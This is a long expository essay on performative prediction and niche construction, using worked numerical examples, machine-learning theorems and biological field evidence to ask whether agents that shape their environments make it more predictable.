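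When $e$ is 1.2, the factor becomes $1 + 0.2k$, which exceeds 1 for every positive $k$, so smaller steps only delay the divergence. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) proves more generally that learning in small steps can fail for any step size once the conditions no longer hold. The direction of the feedback therefore matters as well as its strength. An agent can compensate for self-defeating predictions by taking smaller steps, but not for predictions that reinforce themselves too strongly.

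An agent's predictions can also settle if it learns from more of its past data. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, analyse an agent that refits on all the data it has seen instead of only the latest. With $e$ at −1.2, its predictions are 0, 10, 4, 4.4, 4.48, approaching 4.55, because each new observation is a smaller share of the data than the one before.

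Farina and Perdomo's theorem is much more general, because it puts no limit on how the data respond to the model and also covers data that depend on the history of past models. It concerns regret, which is how much worse a learner has done than the best single model it could have kept throughout. Some learning methods make average regret shrink towards zero whatever data they receive. If one of these methods runs for $T$ rounds and we then choose at random among the $T$ models it produced, no single model would beat this mixture by more than the average regret on the data the mixture brings about.

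An agent's behaviour can settle without its world becoming easier to predict, so this result supports the control view less decisively than it seems to. Farina and Perdomo discuss a world in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most ½ and 0 if it is higher. An agent that refits on only the latest outcome alternates between predicting 0 and 1 for ever. An agent that starts from 0 and refits on all past outcomes predicts 0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, and so on towards ½. Its predictions become almost constant, but the outcome keeps switching between 0 and 1, so each prediction is wrong by about ½.

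The theorem also requires the models to come from a bounded range. Suppose predictions must lie between 0 and 100, and $e$ is 1.2. Refitting now raises the prediction to 100, where the outcome is 130. Since 100 is the closest permitted prediction, the agent stays there and is stable, but its prediction is 30 too low every time.

Choosing among old models at random is needed because a single stable model may not exist, or may be very hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a better method than refitting could find one when $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ exceeds 1. This is easy when there is a single number to predict, as the example shows, but the paper proves that with many parameters it is as hard as finding equilibria in general games, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The difficulty begins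 almost immediately above 1 if the answer must be precise, and it persists even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift along a straight line, as in the example.

### Stable but bad

An agent might try to make the loop settle by changing its own learning rule. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) describes a method with a parameter that users can set to make refitting converge. A common way to add curvature to the loss is to penalise large parameter values, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can destroy the stable points worth reaching. If the agent with $e$ at −1.2 adds a penalty of $\theta^2/2$ to its loss, it settles on a prediction of 3.125 when the outcome is 6.25, so its prediction stays at half the true value.

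Even without a penalty, a stable point is only the best response to the data it produces, and another model might have produced better data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models and the best ones lie within a distance of $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of each other, where $L_z$ limits how much the loss can change as the data change. An agent that settles is therefore close to the best model when feedback is weak, but with moderate feedback the bound may be too loose to rule out any model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable point can be the worst point available, even when the loss is strongly curved.

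An invented bakery stall shows how that can happen. Baking $\theta$ trays costs $\theta^2/2$. The more the baker bakes, the better known her stall becomes, so the price per tray is $0.75\theta$. She starts with 8 trays and sells them at 6 each, for a profit of $48 - 32 = 16$. But she treats the price as given, and at a price of 6 her best plan is to bake 6 trays. The price then falls to 4.5, so she bakes 4.5 trays, and her output keeps shrinking toward zero. The feedback strength is 0.75, which is low enough for the theorem to guarantee that she settles, but she settles at zero, where she earns nothing. Any other amount would have earned her $0.25\theta^2$.

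Each decision she makes is right for the price she sees, and her surroundings change less each round, so by her own measure the world is becoming more predictable. But she overlooks her effect on the price, and refitting never reveals this mistake because she treats the latest price as given each time.

The same can happen when an agent aims only to be accurate. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, reviews a long dispute among social scientists over whether public forecasts can be accurate. Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast may act in ways that make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that there is an accurate forecast that allows for its own influence. Perdomo shows that a forecaster can also find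 one efficiently, however people respond, if outcomes are bounded and the forecaster can randomise. These forecasts are calibrated both overall and within subgroups, so events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.

But Perdomo also proves that such forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose people respond to a forecast in a way that makes an event's real chance equal whatever the forecaster announces. A forecaster who always announces 50% is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help predict whether the event will happen on any given occasion. If the forecaster always announced 100% instead, the event would always happen and the forecast would always be right. Announcing 50% therefore produces the least predictable world available, and the calibration record would not show that a more predictable one was possible.

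A forecaster who noticed this could make the world more predictable by steering it, as the news recommender did when it narrowed its audience. The convergence theorem is about agents that merely settle, not agents that push their surroundings towards predictability.

### Several learners at once

Most environments contain more than one agent that learns. Suppose two agents predict the same quantity, which now equals 10 minus 0.7 times the sum of their predictions. Either agent would settle if the other kept its prediction fixed, because its own feedback strength is only 0.7. But if both start at 0 and refit every round, their predictions go to 10, −4, then 15.6, and continue to diverge because their combined feedback strength is 1.4. Neither agent could find the cause by examining only its own influence, which has not grown.

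Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, prove that a group of learners converges on a stable and optimal outcome under suitable conditions, but can become unstable and eventually chaotic in the formal sense when the agents' updates are too large. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting point grow until the paths no longer resemble each other, so an observer who knows the exact equations but has a slightly wrong measurement can't forecast far ahead.

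Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to several learners. The extended theorem guarantees that no learner could have done much better over the whole history by keeping one fixed model. It does not rule out chaos, so the models can still keep changing without any pattern that an observer could use.

### When the data never stop moving

If the loop doesn't settle, an agent still needs to know how far it can trust its own record. Zaichyk (2025), in *Learning under Distributional Drift*, studies the gap between an agent's measured performance so far and its expected performance on the next distribution it will meet. After $T$ steps, the expected gap is at most of order

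$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{C_T}{T}$$

The first term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate. $C_T$ is the total distance the data distribution has moved, measured by how easy it is to distinguish neighbouring distributions statistically. It adds the drift that would have happened anyway to the drift that the agent's actions cause, in the same units, so we can compare them.

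If the constants in the bound are 1 and the distribution moves by 0.05 at every step, the bound is 0.10 after 400 steps and 0.055 after 40,000. No amount of further data will bring it below 0.05. This limit depends on the average speed of the drift, so data that keep circling through the same small region worsen the agent's record just as data that move steadily in one direction do.

Zaichyk also proves a matching lower bound for a class of well-behaved problems, so a better proof could not remove the drift term for that class. A policy can reduce the drift by summarising the environment stably, or sustain it by reacting to passing fluctuations. This is consistent with the averaging agent, whose environment became steadier once the agent stopped reacting fully to the latest observation.

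The most awkward result for the control view is that an agent may be unable to tell from its performance record alone that its next results will differ from its past ones by about $C_T/T$. It could score well and still be wrong about how well it will do next. Zaichyk's experiments suggest that monitoring features of the data can provide some warning, but someone has to choose those features well, or the monitoring can miss the drift that matters.

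### An environment that flips between two states

In all these models, the agent's influence on its environment is fixed. *Constructing stability* (Lee, Flack and Krakauer, 2024) instead lets agents differ in whether they slow their environment down or speed it up.

The environment is in one of two states, like food that is more plentiful on the left or on the right. In their main illustration the bias is mild, about 60% to 40%. At each step the environment switches to the opposite bias with probability $1/\tau_E$, so a large $\tau_E$ means a slow environment. The agent takes a noisy reading of the bias and blends it with its previous estimate:

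$$h(t+1) = (1-b)\,\hat{h}(t+1) + b\,h(t)$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the new reading, $h$ is the agent's estimate, and $b$ is the weight on the past. Old readings fade over a time $\tau_m = -1/\ln b$, the length of the agent's memory. When $b = 0.9$, $\tau_m$ is about 9.5 steps.

An agent also changes how often the environment switches, and by more when its estimate is close to the truth. If the true bias is $h_E$, the probability of a switch at the next step is

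$$q = \frac{1}{\tau_E}\left[1 + \alpha\,\frac{v^2}{(h-h_E)^2+v^2}\right]$$

The number $v$ sets how close the estimate has to be for the agent to have much effect. The agent is a stabilizer if $\alpha$ is negative, a destabilizer if it is positive, and passive if it is zero.

Lee and colleagues plot the case where $\tau_E$ is 5, $v$ is 0.1, $h_E$ is 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 0.95 in either direction. A passive agent faces a 20% chance of a switch at every step. With an exactly correct estimate, a stabilizer reduces that to 1% and a destabilizer raises it to 39%. If the estimate has the right size but the wrong direction, the chances are 18.9% and 21.1%, close to the passive agent's 20%. In this model, an agent needs an accurate estimate of its environment to stabilize it, so better learning and greater control come together, at least for stabilizers.

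Memory has an ideal length. If it is too short, the agent relies on a few noisy readings, and if it is too long, the agent goes on acting on the old state after the environment has switched. A long memory costs the agent a poor fit for about $\tau_m$ steps after each switch, and the total penalty grows as $\tau_m^2/\tau_E$. The benefit, from averaging more readings, grows only as the logarithm of $\tau_m$. Setting the marginal cost equal to the marginal benefit gives $\tau_m/\tau_E \propto 1/\tau_m$, so for slow environments

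$$\tau_m^* \propto \tau_E^{1/2}, \qquad \bar{D}^* \propto \tau_E^{-1/2}$$

where $\bar{D}^*$ is the error that remains with the best memory. If the environment becomes four times slower, the best memory is twice as long and the remaining error is half as large. Suppose the best memory was 10 steps in an environment that switched every 100. After the slowing it is 20 steps in 400, so the agent needs to remember a smaller share of each episode and still fits it better.

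The error $\bar{D}$ is the agent's extra surprisal beyond that of a perfectly informed agent. Slowing the environment can reduce only this extra surprisal. With a 60–40 bias, an agent that knows the bias exactly still has an average surprisal of about 0.97 bits per observation, while one that never learns has 1 bit. Stabilizing therefore removes at most 0.03 bits in this example. The gain would be larger with a stronger bias, but the scaling laws concern how the gain changes, whatever its size.

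As with the simulated maze, the modellers chose whether the agent's influence would help it, here by setting the sign of $\alpha$. But Lee and colleagues also ask which kind of agent would win a competition, and this gives a reason to expect one sign or the other.

### Free riders on a calm world

In a population made up entirely of stabilizers, the agents have memories that suit the slow world they maintain. If a few passive agents appear, they live in the same slow world without helping to keep it slow, so it speeds up a little. The best memory length is now slightly shorter than the stabilizers'. Passive agents with the shorter memory fit the world better than the stabilizers do, so they spread, and the world speeds up again. This continues until there are no stabilizers left. Lee and colleagues compare this process to the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource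 because each gets the whole benefit of using it and bears only part of the damage.

A few stabilizers can also invade a passive population, because each addition slows the world and favours the longer memories that stabilizers have. Lee and colleagues compare the pairings and find that some other type can invade nearly every pure population, and that no type wins in general. A shared environment might therefore pass through calm and volatile periods as the mix of agents changes, even if every agent is well adapted to the conditions it meets.

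Stabilizing evolves reliably only when stabilizers can keep the benefit to themselves. Lee and colleagues suggest food caches, scent signals that competitors can't detect, and concealment as ways to do this. Stabilizers then do better than their competitors however fast the environment changes, and slower stabilizers do better than faster ones, so the population evolves towards ever slower environments. Destabilizers can invade only if everyone has to live in the environment they have disturbed, because otherwise they alone suffer from the disturbance.

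The preprint *Outsourcing Memory Through Niche Construction* (Lee, Flack and Krakauer, 2023) defines an agent's total penalty as its error plus weighted penalties for memory, for stabilizing, or slowing, the environment and for precise senses. The memory penalty is $\log_2(1+1/\tau_m)$, which is 1 bit for a memory of one step and 0.14 bits for a memory of ten, so it is largest for agents that must keep tracking new states. Stabilizers do well when the memory penalty has a large weight and the penalty for slowing the environment has a small one. (A caption in the preprint reverses the effect of the memory penalty, but the formula agrees with the main text.) The journal version drops these penalties and reaches the same conclusion about keeping the benefit private, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the particular penalties.

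This substantially qualifies the control view. An agent may be able to stabilize its environment and still not do so, because its competitors would gain as much as it would. When stabilizing is worthwhile, it is because others can't use the result, which is a reason to doubt that a world predictable to the agent will also be predictable to others.

### Which way capability pushes

A more capable agent usually has more influence, so its feedback strength is greater. It probably also relearns faster and better foresees the effects of its own actions. Some of these changes counteract others, and the example $10 + e\theta$ can show how they combine.

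Suppose the agent believes that raising its prediction by 1 will change the outcome by $\hat{e}$. When $e$ is −1.2 and the agent knows it, a prediction that is 10 too low needs to rise by only 10/2.2, or 4.55, because the outcome will come down to meet it. In general, each round multiplies the agent's distance from the stable point by

$$1 - k\,\frac{1-e}{1-\hat{e}}$$

The loop settles if this factor is between −1 and 1. In the original theorem, refitting happens at full speed with no foresight, so $k$ is 1 and $\hat{e}$ is 0.

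| Feedback $e$ | Speed $k$ | Foreseen effect $\hat{e}$ | Factor | Settles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 1 | 0 | −0.9 | Yes, slowly |
| −2.7 | 1 | 0 | −2.7 | No |
| −2.7 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.85 | Yes, slowly |
| −2.7 | 1 | −1.35 | −0.57 | Yes |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | No |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.9 | 3 | No, and faster |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.33 | Yes |

Tripling the agent's influence from −0.9 to −2.7 stops the loop from settling, but it settles again if the agent relearns at half speed. An agent that gained both influence and learning speed would therefore be worse off than one that gained only influence and kept learning slowly. Faster learning always helped in the earlier calculation of the unfamiliar share of an agent's situations, but here it can do harm because the agent's response to new data changes the data.

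Foresight does more good than caution. When predictions defeat themselves, it needn't even be accurate, and an agent that foresees half of its own effect will always settle, however strong the feedback. When predictions reinforce themselves, partial foresight can be worse than none. If the true feedback is 1.2, an agent that estimates it at 0.9 moves away from the stable point faster than one that ignores its own influence, because it is right to make large corrections but makes them in the wrong direction.

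An agent can learn $\hat{e}$ by observing the results of its earlier choices. If it knows the response is a straight line, two observations are enough. Predictions of 0 and 10 produced outcomes of 10 and −2, which gives a slope of −1.2 and a stable prediction of 4.55. *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (Bracale, Maity and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this in a less artificial case. An employer hires everyone who scores above a threshold on a test, and workers decide whether acquiring the skill is worth the cost. The employer tries several thresholds and records what share of workers become skilled under each. It uses these results to estimate how the cost varies among workers, which lets it predict what they would do under a threshold it has never used. It can then choose a threshold that suits the workforce that threshold will produce, which the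 baker did not do.

The method assumes that the threshold affects the data only through the workers' choices, and that the employer knows how skilled and unskilled workers score. Bracale and colleagues point out that a wrong account of how people respond can prevent a learner from finding the right solution. The method also requires experiments, and each trial threshold changes some workers' decisions about their training. Such experiments may be acceptable for a hiring test, but not for an action the agent can take only once.

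None of these papers measures how influence, learning speed and foresight grow together in a real agent, so they don't show the overall effect of capability, but they suggest that the order in which these grow matters. An agent that has just gained influence still has estimates of its own effects from when it was weaker. If its predictions are self-defeating and it knew its old effect exactly, the loop can still settle after its influence doubles, even if the agent keeps using the old estimate. If its influence triples, from −2 to −6, the factor is −1.33 and the loop doesn't settle. With reinforcing feedback, even doubling from 0.6 to 1.2 stops the loop from settling.

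## What evidence from biology says about self-made environments

The feedback models don't show whether real agents push their surroundings towards conditions that suit them. Biologists have field data that bear on this, because they have long measured natural selection in wild animals and plants, some of which live in surroundings that organisms built or chose.

### Cancelling a change and starting one

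In counteractive niche construction, organisms cancel all or part of a change in their environment. *The niche construction perspective*, an introduction to the field, gives the example of wasps and bees that warm a cold nest by working their muscles and cool a hot one with drops of water, which evaporate. In inceptive niche construction, organisms start a change instead, for example by moving into a new habitat, and so may face conditions that their ancestors never did.

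We would expect counteractive construction on the control view, while on the mismatch view trouble begins with inceptive construction. One lineage can do both, as earthworms did when they moved onto land and then kept the soil moist.

A single act can also make one part of an animal's environment more predictable and another part less so. *Niche construction, sources of selection and trait coevolution* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Endler, 2017) discusses the spider's web, which helps the spider catch food but exposes it to birds. Some spiders have evolved defences against this danger, such as building dummy spiders on the web. A nest shelters eggs but gives other animals something to steal, occupy or lay their own eggs in. Laland and colleagues expect organisms to improve the conditions that their construction mainly concerns, while creating mismatches elsewhere. A web may therefore make a spider's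 meals more predictable but its enemies less predictable.

They also argue that side effects tend to be regular. Seabirds feed at sea and defecate on land, and their droppings kept some of the Aleutian Islands fertile enough for grass. After people introduced Arctic foxes, which ate the birds, the grassland turned to tundra. The example shows that a side effect can be steady while the animals are present, but not that side effects tend to help the animals that cause them. Even when a side effect is harmful, animals can learn or evolve to cope with it if it is steady.

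### Is selection steadier in surroundings that organisms made?

Natural selection in the wild often changes direction. On the Galápagos island of Daphne Major, Peter and Rosemary Grant found that selection on body size and beak shape in two finch species changed several times during their study. They concluded that nobody could have predicted at the start what form the birds would have at the end. A breeder, by contrast, favours the same trait in every generation and can be fairly sure of getting more of it. Laland and colleagues proposed that niche construction falls between the two in predictability, because organisms that regulate their surroundings keep facing similar demands.

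*Niche Construction Affects the Variability and Strength of Natural Selection* (Clark, Deffner and colleagues, 2020) tested this proposal on published selection gradients, which measure how strongly fitness, usually survival or number of offspring, depends on a trait after allowing for related traits. If the gradient for leg length is 0.1, an animal whose legs are one standard deviation longer than average has about 10% higher fitness than average.

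They collected 1,045 gradients from studies that followed the same trait in the same population over several years, and 257 from studies that compared populations in different places. Two coders, who could not see the values of the gradients, sorted them by the source of selection. A source counted as constructed if it consisted mainly of things that organisms had made or chosen and kept within bounds, such as nests and burrows. It counted as not constructed if organisms had little effect on it, and as mixed if both influences were clearly present. The main results leave out borderline cases:

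| | Constructed | Mixed | Not constructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between years | 48 gradients, 3 studies | 443 gradients, 11 studies | 488 gradients, 18 studies |
| Comparisons between places | 71 gradients, 2 studies | 68 gradients, 2 studies | 102 gradients, 9 studies |

For the comparison between years, the model of each gradient $\beta$ is

$$\beta_{ijk} = \mu_k + u_{jk} + m_{ijk} + e_{ijk}$$

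Here $\mu_k$ is the average for one category of source, and $u_{jk}$ is how far a given trait in a given population departs from that average. The term $m_{ijk}$ is sampling error, whose size comes from the standard errors in the original studies. The last term, $e_{ijk}$, is the remaining change from year to year. If its standard deviation is $\sigma$, the gradients in two randomly chosen years differ by $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ on average.

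Selection varied less from year to year when the source was constructed or mixed than when it was not constructed. The 99% credible intervals, the ranges that contain the true values with 99% probability according to the model, did not overlap. Clark and colleagues plot the variances on an axis that ends at 0.015. With a variance of 0.015, selection in two random years would differ by about 0.14. For example, the advantage of longer legs might be 14 percentage points greater in one year than in the other.

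The result survived most of the checks. It held for physical structures alone, for choices of habitat or food, and whether the species under selection or another species did the regulating. Clark and colleagues also ran 1,000 trials in which they put a random 10% of the data in the wrong category, and the 95% intervals still did not overlap in 98.3% of them. Laland adds in *Organism-Constructed Environments are Different* that the coders had never published on niche construction and that one of Clark's co-authors, John Endler, describes himself as a sceptic about the theory.

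The comparison between places is much weaker. Variation was slightly lower overall for constructed and mixed sources, but higher in the few studies that measured both kinds of source. The place data may be too sparse. When Clark and colleagues cut the yearly data to the same size, the difference between categories disappeared in 28% of trials.

Selection from constructed sources was also somewhat weaker, which may explain much of its steadiness. A further analysis indicated that the lower variation came mainly from differences in the strength of selection, not its direction. If a nest halves the effect of the weather on chicks, it also halves the difference between a harsh year and a mild one, so the same buffering makes selection both weaker and steadier.

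Clark and colleagues found little difference between the categories in consistency, the share of total variation that lies between traits or populations rather than between years. Constructed sources showed less variation of both kinds, which helps to explain this result, because consistency stays the same when both fall in proportion. For example, if the variance is 0.010 between traits and 0.005 between years, consistency is two thirds. If construction halves both, consistency is still two thirds, even though the variance in gradients between years has halved.

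The criteria for classing a source as constructed pose a more serious problem for the control view. The coders counted a source as constructed only if organisms kept conditions within bounds, and classed it as not constructed if several species were changing the environment in conflicting ways. The result therefore applies to organisms that do regulate their surroundings, and is little evidence of how often organisms' changes amount to regulation. Only eight gradients involved inceptive construction, in which organisms' changes create new selection, and these were too few to analyse, so the comparison fairly tests only counteractive construction.

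The purely constructed cases in the yearly data come from three studies, and the coders mostly relied on the original researchers' opinions about what caused selection. Clark and colleagues call their analysis provisional. *What's new about niche construction theory?*, a summary by supporters, less cautiously describes selection from regulated surroundings as "consistently weaker and less variable".

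The response to selection depends on heritability, the share of variation in a trait that parents can pass on genetically, so an observer could not forecast evolution from selection alone, even if selection were perfectly steady. *Niche construction in quantitative traits* (Fogarty and Wade, 2022) uses models to show that niche construction can change heritability as well as selection. If construction halves the selection gradient from 0.2 to 0.1 but doubles heritability from 0.2 to 0.4, the trait still changes by 0.04 standard deviations per generation, while an observer who measured only selection would expect evolution to slow down.

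### Old dispositions in modern surroundings

People have changed their surroundings more than any other animal, so they should be an informative case. Evolutionary psychologists have often used them as an example of mismatch. They argue that selection fitted human minds to hunting and gathering in small groups in Africa, which is how our ancestors spent most of the last two million years, and that cities, cars and computers arrived too recently for our minds to have adapted. This mismatch involves evolved dispositions rather than learned heuristics, but the problem has the same structure.

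Laland and Brown (2006), in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*, accept that every organism lags behind its environment to some extent, because evolution takes time. They dispute the claim that the lag is unusually large in humans. One of their arguments is that people build things to suit themselves. A cup suits a creature with nimble fingers that easily reach its mouth, and is of little use to most others. An air-conditioned flat looks nothing like the savanna, but the temperature inside may be closer to what a human body needs than the temperature outside.

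When people create a problem, they can often solve it by building something else. Crowding and poor sanitation in early towns helped spread diseases such as measles, smallpox and typhoid, and many towns eventually built drains, sewage works and clean water supplies. Laland and Brown expect such cultural solutions to come faster than genetic ones and often to make genetic change unnecessary. They note that glasses reduce the disadvantage of poor eyesight and so relax selection against the genes involved. Short-sighted people are then well suited to their surroundings as long as they have their glasses.

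Where culture fails, Laland and Brown expect genes to change, perhaps within a few hundred years. They cite a review by Kingsolver and colleagues that put the median selection gradient at 0.16, enough to shift a trait by one standard deviation in 25 generations, or about 500 years for humans. This holds if heritability is 0.25 (25 × 0.16 × 0.25 = 1) and selection stays in the same direction throughout, but Laland and colleagues later wrote that such strong, consistent selection is fairly uncommon in the wild. Even at that rate, genetic change would be too slow to have adapted people to inventions as recent as the car.

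Laland and Brown's main evidence that people remain well adapted is the size of the human population. It grew fastest after people took up farming and then industry, which would be surprising if these changes had left people poorly adapted to their environment. This is good evidence against the idea that modern life is a disaster for human reproduction, but reproduction is only a rough measure of how well people suit their environment. A population can grow because one invention saves many children, even if several others make adults ill, particularly if the illness comes after they have had children. Population growth also doesn't show that people find the world predictable.

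*Through Time and Across Traits* argues that a lineage that keeps transforming the resources it depends on faces the same selective problem again in a more intense form. Hunters who get better at killing large animals leave fewer for the next generation, which then has to hunt even better. If so, people could solve each problem they create and still keep facing more, so fast adaptation would occur alongside frequent mismatch between people and their environment.

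### Milk, malaria and sugar

Dairying is the best-known example supporting Laland and Brown's view. Adults need the enzyme lactase to digest lactose, the main sugar in milk, but many produce little lactase. Genes that keep lactase active are common in societies with a long history of dairy farming. A comparative analysis by Holden and Mace found that dairying spread before the genes did, so people changed their food supply and then evolved to suit it.

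The history of dairying partly supports both sides. People began dairying before their bodies were suited to it, and the mismatch lasted for generations before natural selection reduced it. But lactase activity is a relatively simple trait, and evolutionary psychologists say that minds depend on many genes working together and so change slowly. Laland and Brown answer that small genetic changes can have large effects on complex traits, and that nobody knows the genetic basis of the mental mechanisms in dispute. This gap in knowledge is a reason to doubt both positions, so the milk case does not settle how fast minds can change.

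Kwa-speaking yam farmers in West Africa cleared forest for their crops, which left more standing water where malaria-spreading mosquitoes bred. The sickle-cell gene became more common because one copy protects against malaria. Neighbouring Kwa speakers who farm differently do not show the same increase. Laland and Brown count the increase as a restoration of fit. The population is better adapted overall because people with one copy are protected, but people with two copies have sickle-cell disease. If 10% of the gene copies in a population are the sickle-cell version and people pair at random, 18% of people carry one copy and 1% carry two.

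Laland and Brown concede the case of energy-rich food. Our ancestors probably benefited from a strong taste for sugar, fat and salt, which were scarce. Modern producers have made them abundant, and many people eat enough to become obese or ill. Laland and Brown suggested in 2006 that diet pills or other medicine might eventually solve the problem. Appetite-reducing drugs such as semaglutide now do so for some people, who tend to regain weight if they stop taking them.

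People have got much of what they wanted from their food supply, such as cupboards full of biscuits to suit their taste for sugar, so obesity doesn't show that they have lost control of it. That taste used to be a decent guide to what a body needed, but it is a poor guide in a shop. The control view predicts that capable agents will make the world match their preferences, but it doesn't imply that those preferences still track what is good for them.

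The mismatch damages the eater's health, but her behaviour is still predictable, like that of the habitual popcorn eaters in the cinema.

### Traps that somebody else has made

In what biologists call an evolutionary trap, a rapid environmental change, usually caused by humans, makes a formerly reliable cue lead an animal into a bad choice. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is normally over the water. Lights from hotels and street lamps behind the beach can draw them inland, where many die. Mayflies find water by the way its surface polarises light. Dry roads polarise light similarly, so some mayflies lay their eggs on them.

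These animals still behave predictably. Anyone who knows that the turtles move toward light, and where the lamps are, can predict their route, and conservationists rely on this when they ask hotels to turn off their lights. A mismatch between an animal's rule and its environment makes behaviour hard to predict mainly when the observer does not know the rule, or when the animal has no rule that applies and acts haphazardly. For example, an observer who has only watched turtles on dark beaches, and thinks they are drawn to the sea itself, will predict the wrong route on a lit beach.

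Evolutionary traps show how badly a behavioral rule can fail after an animal's surroundings change, but they are poor evidence that an agent's own influence leads it astray. The animals that suffer mostly have little power over the change, while the people who caused it can carry on much as before. Turtles harmed by a hotel, for example, did not build it. Laland and Brown make a similar concession about logging, which gives companies profits and homeowners timber while golden lion tamarins lose their forest. Their claim that humans construct the world to suit themselves is consistent with humans making it unsuitable for other species.

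The people who change an environment can also be different from the people who fit it badly, as a casino's owners are different from its regular gamblers. So when humans fit badly in an environment that humans changed, this does not show that anyone's own power has backfired.

### Populations with somewhere else to go

For a case in which a population's own changes do threaten it, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments*, simulated an environment made of separate niches. Each niche has a natural state, which differs slightly from its neighbours', and inhabitants push that state up or down. A higher state supports more individuals. Half of what earlier generations built survives into the next, so the built part $b$ changes by the rule

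$$b_{g} = 0.5\,b_{g-1} + A_g$$

where $A_g$ is the total push from individuals that reproduce there in generation $g$. If the push stays constant, the built part settles at twice that amount. If everyone leaves, only an eighth of it remains after three generations.

Each individual carries genes for the environmental state it prefers, how wide a range of states it tolerates, how fast its genes mutate, and how strongly and in which direction it changes its environment. A wider tolerance lets it live in more niches but makes it less fit in the niche that suits it best. An individual dies without offspring if no niche falls within its range.

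With a single niche, the population died out in all ten runs, half of them after it pushed the environment's state up and half after it pushed the state down. In the run that Nisioti and Moulin-Frier describe in detail, the population's preferences shifted, its tolerance widened and its mutation rate stayed high, but it still went extinct after about 250 generations. It had changed its environment faster than it could adapt, as the mismatch view predicts.

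More niches made extinction less common. It happened in four of ten runs with 20 niches, three with 50 and two with 100. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier say in their discussion that populations go extinct only when there is a single niche, but that is inconsistent with these counts. With ten runs per setting, the drop from ten extinctions to four is unlikely to be chance, but the further drop from four to two could easily be.

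Having other niches helps because a population can move out and let its effects fade. In one run with 100 niches, the population repeatedly made a group of niches uninhabitable, moved to those on either side, and came back when the damage had decayed. The population still went extinct when individuals began to push the state upwards and its mutation rate was too low for it to keep up.

In nine of the ten runs with 100 niches, the population followed its own changes to an end of the range, four times to one end and five times to the other. Populations that could not construct stayed near the middle. An observer who had seen a few runs could therefore predict that a constructing population would probably reach an end, but could predict which end no better than chance. Which end it reached depended on a small early imbalance in the pushes, which then reinforced itself.

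Wasps keep their nest stable by warming it when it is cold and cooling it when it is hot. Individuals in these simulated populations can't do this, because each one pushes its niche in the same direction by the same amount whatever state the niche is in. Since they can't counteract changes on purpose, the simulation is mostly about inceptive construction. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier suggest letting individuals respond to the state of the niche as a next step. This might save some of the single-niche populations if the response were quick enough.

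### From populations to single learners

Some of this evidence also applies to a single agent that learns within its lifetime. In the comparative study, selection was steadier in regulated surroundings even when another species had regulated them, which suggests that the steadiness comes from the surroundings themselves. A learner in a nest that stays warm has less to relearn from month to month, however the nest came about. The benefit of having somewhere else to go doesn't depend on genes either. A gardener who ruins one bed with too much fertiliser can plant in another, if she has one, while rain washes the fertiliser out of the first.

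Individuals also adjust their fit to the environment, much as populations do. *How Individualized Niches Arise* separates the same three options as Kirsh did: changing the environment, moving elsewhere and changing oneself. It illustrates each with an animal whose fitness rises as a result. *Scale-free Niche Construction* argues that the feedback between organisms and niches is general, with examples from psychology, robotics and AI. Such examples can show that the pattern occurs in single agents, but finding out how often they succeed would require measurements like those on selection gradients.

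Clark and colleagues expected construction to buffer selection because earlier selection had shaped the constructing behaviour. Birds whose ancestors built bad nests are rare, for example, because bad nests kill chicks. This reason for expecting an organism's changes to help it applies less easily to an agent that has just gained a new power over its surroundings, because selection has not shaped how the agent uses that power. The agent can use experience or foresight instead, as people did with drains, but until it does, there is little reason to assume that its changes will help it, as a nest does, rather than harm it, as a polluted river does.

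Selection also requires competing types. *Why developmental niche construction is not selective niche construction* defines the selective niche by whatever determines the relative fitness of types in a population, and a single learner is not a population. The dairying societies came to digest milk because people with the right genes left more descendants and so became a larger share of the population. An early herder who felt ill after drinking milk could avoid it, but experience could not have given him the gene.

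The closest match in machine learning is population-based training, which Krueger and colleagues used with their simulated recommender. Evidence about selection applies fairly directly to such a system, because the training itself selects among learners. It applies less to a single program that keeps running, changes its surroundings and is then affected by those changes.

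## How controlled environments produce new surprises

Whatever lives in a regulated environment tends to face steadier demands, but that steadiness can cause problems later. An agent that removes every small disturbance may become more exposed to large ones or lose its ability to cope with them. Parts of the environment may also adapt to the agent's control until the control stops working, as bacteria do when doctors keep using the same antibiotic.

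### Putting out every small fire

In most landscapes, people expect firefighters to put out every wildfire. Wood and dead leaves that would have burned build up instead, making later fires more intense and harder to stop, which is known as the fire suppression paradox. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) describes another effect, called the suppression bias, that doesn't depend on fuel. Crews can usually stop a mild fire early but can do little about an intense one, so the fires that escape are mostly severe.

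Hardly any landscape is free of fire suppression, so Kreider and colleagues estimated its effect by simulation. They generated 1,000 ignitions with random dates and weather, then let each fire burn without suppression and under four kinds of suppression. In the most aggressive kind, crews reached every fire after an hour. The researchers did this at 25 levels of dryness and, separately, at 25 levels of fuel, and repeated everything 40 times.

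| | No suppression | Maximum suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Share of burned area from the largest 1% of fires | 4% | 91% |
| Time for burned area to double as the climate dries | 39 years | 14 years |
| Time for burned area to double as fuel builds up | 94 years | 19 years |

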